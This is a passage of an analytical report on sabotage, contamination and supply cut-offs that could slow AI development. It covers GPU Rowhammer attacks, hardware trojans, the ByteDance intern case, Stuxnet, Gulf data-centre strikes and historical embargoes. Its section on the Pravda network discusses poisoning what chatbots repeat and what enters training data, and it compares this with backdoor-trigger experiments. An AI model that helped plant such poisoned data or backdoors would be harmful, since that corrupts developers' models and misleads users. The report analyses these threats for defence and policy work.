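An attacker can induce memory errors without touching the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, and used the flipped bits to make AI models less accurate. Later attacks took control of the wider system. *GPUThor* (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flipped bits as earlier GPU attacks and defeated error-correcting memory, which Nvidia recommends as the main defence.

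The attacker has to run a program on the target's GPU. That is a realistic danger for companies that share rented GPUs, but frontier developers rarely share the machines they train on. Someone who broke into a training cluster could probably spoil the run more easily by changing the software or data. The demonstrations also used cards with a different type of memory from the HBM in leading AI chips.

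To add a malicious circuit, an attacker needs access before the chip is made. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny extra circuit that a factory could insert into a finished design. The circuit stayed inactive until a program carried out an unlikely sequence of operations, then gave that program full control of the machine. The processor was much simpler than an AI chip, and the researchers were taking control of it rather than corrupting a long calculation.

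Few organisations have the access needed to tamper with AI chips. American companies design most of them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so China would find it hard to alter the chips in American data centres. The United States is better placed to tamper with chips bound for China, but an American chipmaker caught doing so could lose customers everywhere.

There is almost no public evidence that anyone has tried to spoil a training run by tampering with an AI chip, and no case of a state or company doing so has been publicly confirmed. Zheng and colleagues report that the vendor's analysis of ByteDance's defective GPUs pointed to wear in the circuits. A well-made implant might be mistaken for wear, but the operator would remove the chip anyway once it began to cause errors.

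### Chinese parts in American data centres

China has easier access to the equipment around the chips. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, by Perrigo, covered a 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They found that many critical components come mostly or entirely from China, and that some have waiting lists of several years. They describe an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They also heard of an attempted attack on another site that, if successful, would have closed it for months.

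The version that Perrigo saw leaves out how the $20,000 attack works, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The attack would also be an act of denial, since nobody could overlook a disabled data centre. American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in infrastructure. One such site is about 1% of a year's spending or less, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack many times to hold the country back. The Harrises also expect China to delay replacement parts, and say that unexplained longer waits would be a sign of it. But waits also lengthen in any building boom, so this sign would be hard to interpret.

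The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is more concerned with tampering. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, warns that attackers could plant backdoors in hardware, cables, cooling or power systems before installation. It considers Chinese-made components especially risky and notes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. According to ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, the AI industry was still not formally designated as critical infrastructure in 2026. The experts identified possible methods of attack but did not show that anyone has used them. The potential damage also depends on the component, since a compromised electrical transformer could cut the power but could not change a model's weights.

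### Refusing chips that work

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American proposals to make exported chips report their location, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The matter was hard for either side to settle because a chip has billions of transistors, too many for a buyer to inspect or for a seller to prove free of backdoors.

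A country that refuses suspect foreign chips loses a lot of output if the suspicion is wrong. If those chips supply half of its compute, giving them up cuts output by a third under the earlier production formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Even if tampered chips would ruin all of the country's AI work, refusing them would raise expected output only if the chance of tampering were above one in three.

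Beijing later allowed companies to train models on the H200, a foreign chip, but steered them to Chinese chips for running finished models. A government worried mainly about corrupted training would not have chosen this policy. It makes more sense if officials feared spying or a remote shutdown, or wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

Suspicion could help China mainly by guaranteeing customers for its domestic chipmakers. They gain income and experience, while AI developers make do with fewer or weaker chips until production catches up. If the United States encouraged such distrust, it could help China escape the chokepoint sooner.

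American buyers face a similar choice over Chinese parts. IAPS recommends moving those supply chains to more trusted countries, which would remove one opportunity for tampering. But some components are already on order for years ahead, so a hurried switch could delay data centres.

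## Recorded cases of sabotage and contamination

Few people have been caught trying to damage an AI system, so the record has to include attacks on other targets. The useful facts about each case are what the attack damaged, how long the damage went unnoticed, how long recovery took, and whether the target ended up in a weaker position.

### The intern at ByteDance

The closest recorded case to deliberate sabotage of AI training is a dispute between ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a doctoral intern. ByteDance accused him of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research project's model training. TechNode (2024) reported that the company dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The intern repeatedly denied the accusation. According to an internal notice described in the South China Morning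 Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, he was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources.

The scale of the damage is disputed. Posts on Chinese social media said the tampering had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 H100 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company called this exaggerated. The company said the intern worked on an advertising technology team, and that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. But its internal notice described a significant waste of resources.

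By a rough calculation, the two versions differ by about seven weeks of computing time on 8,000 chips. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $1.1 million buys 550,000 hours, or less than three days on a cluster that size. A loss of $20 million would equal 52 days, most of the period of the alleged tampering. Legal experts told Chinese media that the sum claimed was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing power. Although a company may want to play down an embarrassing breach, it has little reason to sue for a twentieth of what it lost.

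Judging by the dates, the tampering may have gone unexplained for up to about two months. It did not visibly weaken ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao had 47 million monthly users in September 2024, about four times as many as its nearest domestic rival. In December, a paper the intern had co-written at the company won an award at a leading AI conference, as Xu (2024) reported in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million*.

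If ByteDance's account is right, one junior insider could waste a research team's compute for weeks. A state could recruit someone more patient, with no public grudge, who worked closer to the main training run. But the harm ByteDance described was lost compute. Covert contamination would have to make a company finish a worse model without knowing it, and nobody has claimed that happened at ByteDance.

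### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of one state secretly damaging another's technical programme. The United States and Israel were its main developers, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). The worm infected control systems at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It made the plant's centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the control room displayed normal readings, and managers blamed the breakages on human error.

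Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009 and replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%, in late 2009 or early 2010. At the normal failure rate of up to 10% a year, about 220 would have been expected to break in three months.

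Most of the visible trouble was in one of the plant's three units, which held 18 groups of 164 centrifuges:

| Date | Groups enriching uranium | Spinning but not enriching | Disconnected or idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Security researchers publicly identified the worm in mid-2010, about a year after the version that probably broke these machines began to spread. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). That version interfered with only six of the 18 groups in a unit, perhaps to avoid making the operators suspicious.

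Iran repaired the damage faster than it discovered the cause. Warrick (2011) reported in the Washington Post article *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that, over about six months, United Nations cameras recorded workers removing more than a tenth of the machines and then hundreds of replacements arriving. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose even during the worst three months.

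Experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost. In a follow-up analysis covered by Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), Albright and colleagues called the effect significant, though Iran kept adding to its stockpile. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considered the evidence circumstantial and concluded that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran overall. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, took a position between them, saying that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

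The disagreement is partly about which measure to use. Albright and colleagues compared Natanz's output with what its machines were designed to produce, and it fell well short. Sceptics point to what the plant did produce. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

*Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) estimates that 5,860 machines were producing about 150 kilograms a month, or roughly 26 grams each. At that rate, losing 1,000 machines for six months would have reduced output by about 154 kilograms, a delay of about one month. In June 2009, twelve groups in the damaged unit had been enriching. If Stuxnet caused the drop to six and kept the number there until August 2010, the loss would be a little over two months' output.

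The delay would be longer if the unexplained breakages also made Iran cautious. A third unit of up to 18 groups sat installed but unused from August 2009 to August 2010. Running it for that year would have added about six months' output. Iran may have left it idle for other reasons, but if the breakages were the cause, Iran's caution delayed it more than the broken machines did. Either way, the delay was months rather than years, and Aanonsen notes that Israel and the United States openly attacked Natanz in June 2025.

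In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Lindsay and Kello, Lindsay argues that the elaborate attack on Natanz achieved so little because the need for secrecy limited the damage it could do. The planners could only wear the plant down, since a catastrophic breakdown would have given them away. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the agencies and expertise behind them. Once the world's security researchers had found the worm, they gave Iran free repairs and advice. A saboteur of AI training faces the same conflict between damage and concealment, and would be attacking people who understand software far better than the staff at Natanz did.

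Smuggling exposes a buyer to tampered goods, but it also leaves the buyer with a mix of equipment, which makes it harder to design one attack that works everywhere. A foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged power units that Iran had bought in Turkey for its centrifuges, though the damage was limited. Albright and colleagues thought that Iran's frequent changes of supplier might have protected parts of its centrifuge plant from Stuxnet, which acted only where it found particular makes of equipment.

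Other cyber operations have had similarly short-lived results. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three decades of them and found that they helped in war only when the attacker was much stronger, as when Caracas briefly lost power during an American operation in Venezuela. Russia and Ukraine were more closely matched in 2022, and Russia's attacks on communications and energy systems did limited damage that the victims soon repaired. The United States and China are more evenly matched than any of the pairs in which such attacks worked.

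Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to change this. They compare how fast an attacker does damage with how fast the victim recovers. If Iran could replace 1,000 centrifuges every six months and an attacker could break 1,000 every three months, the number of working centrifuges would keep falling even though each broken one could be replaced. AI could speed up the search for weaknesses enough to sustain such a campaign, but it could also speed up repairs. The argument also applies better to software and power grids than to an AI model whose developers keep clean copies.

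### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to contaminate what AI systems tell their users. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It has few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that it was aimed at software. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

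In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's pages as sources. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that Russia had infected Western AI.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues questioned that conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The chatbots mentioned these sites mostly when asked about obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers called these gaps data voids and thought they explained the results better than deliberate manipulation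 of the models did.

The tests measured different things. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to push, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for help spreading it, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. The Harvard study's lower figure is also specific to its small set of questions.

Neither result shows that the propaganda had entered the models' weights. A chatbot with live search can repeat a false page that the model never saw in training, and search is the more likely cause when the chatbot cites a Pravda page it has just retrieved. A tester could check by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by asking about claims that first appeared after the training data was collected. The provider can remove a retrieved page's influence the same day by blocking the site, but text learned in training can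 affect answers until the developer retrains or corrects the model.

Even if every article from 2024 had entered a training set, the network would have done little to slow a rival. At the average document length in the backdoor experiments, 3.6 million articles would make up 0.04% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, one twenty-fifth of the share that set a developer back by two weeks in the earlier example. There are far more articles than the 250 documents in those experiments, but they repeat political claims and do not train a model to respond to a hidden trigger. A chatbot that is wrong about Ukraine can still write software and design experiments. The campaign may have misled some users, but there is no sign that it delayed any developer or made its models less capable.

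### A supplier shared by rival laboratories

Contamination might spread further if an attacker compromised a supplier that several developers share. Mercor, a three-year-old firm valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software tool that Mercor and thousands of other firms used, and got into Mercor's systems through it. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility (OECD, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*).

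The Mercor breach exposed personal data and possibly the methods leading laboratories use to train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The published accounts describe stolen information but no altered training data, so they do not show that anyone spoiled a model. Mercor had confirmed the breach by 2 April, so the intrusion stayed hidden for about a month at most.

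Meta lost confidence in Mercor and temporarily suspended work with it, even without evidence that Mercor's products were faulty. Two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) describes the incident as a warning to AI suppliers that depend on open-source software. Mercor also faced a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

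One intrusion at a shared supplier such as Mercor could reach the fine-tuning data of three leading American laboratories, and corrupting fine-tuning data takes far less bad material than corrupting a web corpus. But three security teams would be looking for the problem, and a discovery by one would alert the others. Stolen methods are probably also worth more to a competing state than a briefly degraded model, because it can use them at home. An attacker with access to such a supplier might therefore prefer to keep reading its data undetected rather than tamper with it.

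### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. The United States had begun bombing Iran in February. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

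Cloud companies group their data centres into zones so that if a fire or power cut disables one, another can take over. Amazon had three zones in the Emirates and lost two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard backup plans. Banks, payment systems and delivery services suffered outages, according to Kahn (2026) and others. Amazon leaves it to customers to keep backups in distant regions. Those with a copy in Europe, for example, could restart there, while those who had relied on another Emirati zone had to wait or rebuild.

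The damage was public within hours, but repairs were slow. Amazon warned in the first days that recovery would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran hit the sites again later in the war. During a subsequent truce, Amazon's status page still indicated that full service was months away, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported. A few drones thus closed the data centers for about as long as Stuxnet idled its centrifuges, and the attacks did not require the years of preparation that Stuxnet did.

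The effect on AI is harder to judge. The American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes disrupted it, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. The reported outages affected everyday business services, not frontier training. Nothing suggests that the United States fell behind in AI as a result.

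A strike on a large training site could do more harm because so much equipment is in one place. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to estimates in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A developer that lost the site could load a saved copy of its model elsewhere fairly quickly, but would have difficulty finding several hundred thousand idle processors. Many customers of a cloud company can move to another region because they need only a small share of its machines.

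About a month after the first strikes, Iran published a list of American companies it considered military targets in the Gulf, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, an OpenAI project. Clancy and Naugle note that it did not carry out the threat. Iran may have been bluffing or have feared the American response, or the truce may have come before it could act.

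The episode offers only partial support for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states will deter each other by threatening AI projects. It confirms that a state far weaker than the United States can disable American-owned data centres. But Iran attacked during a war that had already started, and it was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The sites were also within easy range, whereas an attack on a data centre in Indiana would need different weapons and carry a far greater risk of retaliation. The case is more relevant to decisions about where to build, because the data centres that American companies put in the Gulf for cheap energy and quick permits are easier to hit than those in the United States.

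### Turning the public against data centres

A rival can also try to stop a data centre from being built. In 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had been producing comments and images in English and Chinese opposing American data centres. Their message was that data centres were raising household electricity bills and could overload the grid and cause blackouts. OpenAI believes that a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments was responsible. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, summarises OpenAI's findings.

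In an earlier campaign in 2022, Chinese operators posed online as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma. Both campaigns targeted projects that would have made the United States less dependent on China or better able to compete with it.

The FDD brief, which relays OpenAI's findings, does not identify any data centre that the campaign delayed. The campaign's influence would be very hard to measure, because many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons and politicians in both parties have proposed limits. OpenAI said the operators were trying to manipulate a legitimate debate, in which the company has a commercial interest because it needs more data centres. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, and Brett Guthrie, the chairman of a House committee, asked the administration to find out whether groups linked to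 China were contributing to the opposition.

If such a campaign did succeed, it would be unusually cheap and its effects would be hard to reverse. A developer can restore a model from a saved copy, but a county that has refused a permit may not reconsider for years. However, evidence that foreign accounts repeated an argument does not show that the argument is wrong or that the local opponents who make it are foreign agents.

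### Cases that never become public

An open strike on a building nearly always enters the record, but a secret operation does so only if the victim discovers it, recognises it as deliberate and lets others find out. The most successful contamination is therefore the least likely to appear among these cases. Discovery can also take years. Researchers first described the version of Stuxnet apparently active in 2007 in 2013, after the worm had already been studied extensively.

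Suppose each secret attack on AI training had a 30% chance of becoming public. With five attacks, the chance that none had become public would be about 17%, and with ten, about 3%. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, there would be a 35% chance that all ten remained secret. The absence of public cases therefore makes a large, careless campaign unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a few careful operations. It is also little help in estimating how many attempts have failed, since a laboratory that blocks an intruder has no obvious reason to announce it.

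The people who do speak may have reasons to play down or exaggerate sabotage. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted to problems with only a limited number of centrifuges, and ByteDance disputed the larger figures for its losses. Lindsay points out that security companies and government agencies benefit when a threat looks serious. Some famous cases may not have happened at all. In one often-cited story, the CIA altered Canadian software that the Soviet Union was planning to steal, and the software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The story comes from a 2004 book by a former American official. The political scientist Thomas Rid found little to corroborate it, although such an explosion should have had plenty of witnesses.

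No public case involves a state attacking a frontier training run. The intern had insider access but no government backing, governments built Stuxnet for a different target, and the data centres Iran hit were mostly doing other work. An operation that combined a state's resources with an insider's access could do more damage than any of these, but there is no recorded case from which to estimate how much.

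## What happened when essential supplies were cut off

No country has yet lost an essential input to AI completely enough to show what would follow. But states have often cut one another off from fuel, metals and machinery. In several cases people had forecast the damage, so their forecasts can be compared with the results.

### Ball bearings and synthetic oil

American planners in 1943 wanted to cripple German arms production by destroying a few key industries, including ball bearings. Engines and machine tools could not run without bearings, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. On 17 August, 200 bombers attacked the plants, and output there in September was 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and another 138 were damaged. They could not sustain such losses and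 did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff searched German records and questioned surviving leaders, found no evidence that these raids measurably affected essential war production. Germany had substantial stocks of bearings and bought more from Sweden. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and the government gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials. The bombs wrecked factory buildings but damaged the machines inside much less, and the industry began to disperse. By autumn 1944 output had returned to its old level.

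Raids on aircraft factories failed for similar reasons. Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, partly because its factories had a lot of unused capacity.

The campaign against oil, which began in May 1944, went very differently. Germany depended for aviation fuel on 13 large synthetic plants and three smaller ones. Their output of it fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. The survey followed the largest plant, Leuna, through repeated raids:

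| Attacks in 1944 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partly running after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Partly running by 3 June, at 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | Restarted after 2 days, at 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Restarted after 3 days, at 35% by 27 July |
| Seven attacks, 28 July to 7 October | Closed until 14 October |

The Leuna oil plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war, although Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing and rebuilding its oil plants. Fuel stocks were practically gone within six months. The air force cut pilot training, and early in 1945 Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

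The first raid on Leuna achieved little more than the raids on Schweinfurt, but the bombers, now protected by long-range fighters, kept coming back. They dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on this one plant, compared with about 12,000 on the whole ball-bearing industry. Synthetic oil plants were vast and hard to disperse. Armies burn fuel every day, so fuel stocks could not last as bearing stocks had. Germany also lost its Romanian oil to the Soviet advance in August. Other industries depended on the same plants. The largest synthetic rubber factory stopped because it got its hydrogen from Leuna, and monthly production of nitrogen, which Germany needed for explosives, fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000.

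Allied armies were invading Germany at the same time, so nobody can say what the loss of oil would have done on its own. Leuna is a discouraging precedent for a state considering strikes on a rival's data centres. Keeping the plant closed took 22 attacks during a total war, and the first stopped production for about ten days.

### Rare earths in 2010

In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stalled. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lamps and polishing powders, and China mined nearly all of the world's supply. A Japanese minister warned that the disruption could greatly slow economic growth.

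Japanese industry suffered little damage. Companies had stockpiles, and one producer kept a year's worth of recyclable magnet waste. Its customers asked it to build up a second year's worth instead of using the first. Japan used so little rare earth by weight that some smuggled cargo on a small ship could meet a substantial part of its needs. Magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, one of the scarcer rare earths, and demand for some of the others never recovered. Japanese investors also backed a mine in Australia.

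It was a mild test, however. China denied imposing an embargo, its customs offices did not all act the same way, and Japanese import records show no obvious pattern of decline. Shipments resumed after Japan released the captain, long before any new mine could have replaced the Chinese supply.

Adaptation can also leave the target stronger. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* examines China's wider restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2010 and concludes that such measures can prompt enough innovation abroad to strengthen the industries they were meant to hurt. Denying chips to China could backfire in the same way. But Japan's new sources of supply proved fragile. Once prices fell, Japanese investors had to rescue the Australian company Lynas, and the American owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California went bankrupt. China still refined most of the world's rare earths at the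 time of its next dispute with Japan.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In March, Bachmann and colleagues forecast that a complete cut-off would cost Germany 1% to 3% of its output in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6% to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF feared the worst crisis since the Second World War. The German chancellor dismissed the economists' modelling as irresponsible. Russia reduced its deliveries in June and stopped them at the end of August.

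*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compared these forecasts with what followed. The German economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures do not show how much it would have grown with Russian gas, but a 12% loss is implausible because it would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12%. Moll and Schularick were judging their own work, since they had co-written the original forecast, but the rival predictions were too far apart for this to matter much.

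Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries, including American gas that arrived through Dutch terminals, so consumption fell by only about 20% (26% in industry and 17% in households). Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass dropped by up to 20%. The damage spread less to the rest of manufacturing than many people had expected, because companies could import products that took a lot of gas to make. Industrial production as a whole declined only slightly.

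Stored gas mattered less than the government had thought. Storage was about 65% full at the end of the winter, and Moll and colleagues calculated that it would still have been about 25% full if the gas had stopped at the end of March 2022. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed with their account but stressed that it depended on good policy. Their models assume that governments let high prices discourage use, which does not always happen.

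Moll and colleagues show that a country needs very little flexibility to get through a shortage of this size. If nothing could replace gas, losing 20% of it would cut production by 20%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, production would fall by 2.7%. Gas makes up a small share of the economy's costs, and the earlier production formula also gives 2.7% when that share is set to 1%. The table applies the same formula and elasticity to larger losses, and to an input with a much larger share of costs.

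| Supply lost | Fall in output, input with a 1% share | Fall in output, input with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 55% | 43% | 53% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |

If an input is a small share of an economy's spending, the economy can withstand a moderate shortage of it but not a severe one. Germany would have been in the middle row until its companies adapted if it had found no replacement for Russian gas, so buying from other foreign suppliers probably helped it more than using less gas did. AI developers belong in the right-hand column because compute is one of their largest costs, so even a shortage as moderate as Germany's would hurt them badly.

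### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1950, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The restrictions eventually covered computers, chips and the equipment to make them. The Soviet Union evaded these controls by using spies and front companies and by copying Western technology. In 1967 it decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had been on sale for about two years. The first copies appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

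Smugglers bought machines as well. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized an advanced American VAX computer that a dealer had sent to the Soviet Union through South Africa. Other shipments got through, but Soviet computing remained years behind.

Evasion worked better when the Soviet Union needed a few machines for a fixed purpose. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied milling equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. A handful of machines was enough, and they stayed useful for years, whereas computing required many machines and a new generation every few years. Stealing a design also did not provide the pure materials and experienced engineers needed to mass-produce it.

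It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Soviet factories had no competitors and few demanding customers, and their chips were often unreliable, so Soviet computing might have lagged even without an embargo. Chinese companies compete fiercely and sell electronics worldwide. The Soviet failure is therefore weak evidence that China will fail too, though Chinese developers also need large numbers of chips and a steady supply of newer ones.

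### Gallium, germanium and antimony

On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and is the largest producer of the other two. AI processors are made mainly of silicon, but data centres use gallium in power-supply chips and in the lasers that send data between servers, and they use germanium in optical fibre. Antimony is more important for ammunition and flame retardants.

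Shortly before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its annual output. No comparable figure exists for the actual loss, but the ban did not stop all shipments. American customs data show that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Each country has only one antimony smelter, so much of the material was almost certainly Chinese. Buyers could still get antimony, but they paid far more than before.

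China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

American buyers have had more than a year to build up stocks, which are cheap to hold because the metals are used in small amounts. China still has some leverage because expanding gallium production elsewhere would take years. Factories outside China could extract gallium while refining aluminium, as several did until cheap Chinese supplies drove them out of the gallium market.

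### Rare earths since 2025

In April 2025 China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. In October China announced broader controls covering five more rare earths and foreign products containing Chinese material. Under these rules, exporters would have needed case-by-case approval for uses in advanced chipmaking.

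This second set of controls never took full effect. China suspended it for a year after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now lasts until 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiate a longer deal. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the pause does not include the April licensing system. That system covers dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strongest magnets. China won a concession from the United States without stopping any American AI project, so a chokepoint can be useful in bargaining even if using it would not be decisive.

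Japan has had no such truce. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan could respond militarily if China attacked Taiwan. China tightened its controls on exports to Japan in January 2026. By July it had shipped Japan no dysprosium or terbium that year, according to trade data in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. *日媒算计：今年上半年，日本关键稀土进口暴跌八成* (Yang, 2026) reports Japanese figures for imports from all countries in the first half of 2026. Compared with the same period of 2024, imports of a dysprosium-iron alloy fell by 82% to 13 tonnes, and those of yttrium oxide fell by 74% to 204 tonnes. Japan had turned to the United States, Australia and Vietnam, but none could supply enough.

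Yttrium matters for AI because toolmakers use it to coat the inside of the machines that etch chips. Naumova (2026), in *FT*, a Kommersant summary of reporting by the Financial Times, put the price in October at $9 a kilogram in China and at least $1,150 elsewhere, more than 100 times as much. Such a gap could not last if smuggling were easy, so these controls evidently leak far less than the antimony ban did. Smuggling is also risky. In May, Chinese authorities detained two employees of a Japanese company over an alleged attempt to take rare-earth products abroad.

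The shortage has taken time to spread. *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) describes company filings from around the middle of the year that showed the effects starting to reach the broader economy. By October, according to Naumova, Japan had only a few months' supply of yttrium left and had asked the US to press China on its behalf. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that exports to Japan of unwrought tungsten, another metal used in chipmaking, were 94.7% lower in August than a year earlier. None of these accounts mentions a chip factory that had to stop production.

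The current restrictions are a much harder test than those of 2010 because they have lasted for most of a year and mainly cover metals that few companies outside China can refine. The chemical company Shin-Etsu plans to build a rare earth plant in Fukui Prefecture (Wang, 2026, *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs*). Japan also hopes to mine the seabed, but industrial-scale trials will not start until 2027. Japan's yttrium stocks will probably run out before either project can help.

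### The Hormuz crisis

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 interrupted supplies that AI depends on, though no one was targeting AI. Most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This held up about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warned that helium shortages threatened the supply of AI chips (Fortune, 2026).

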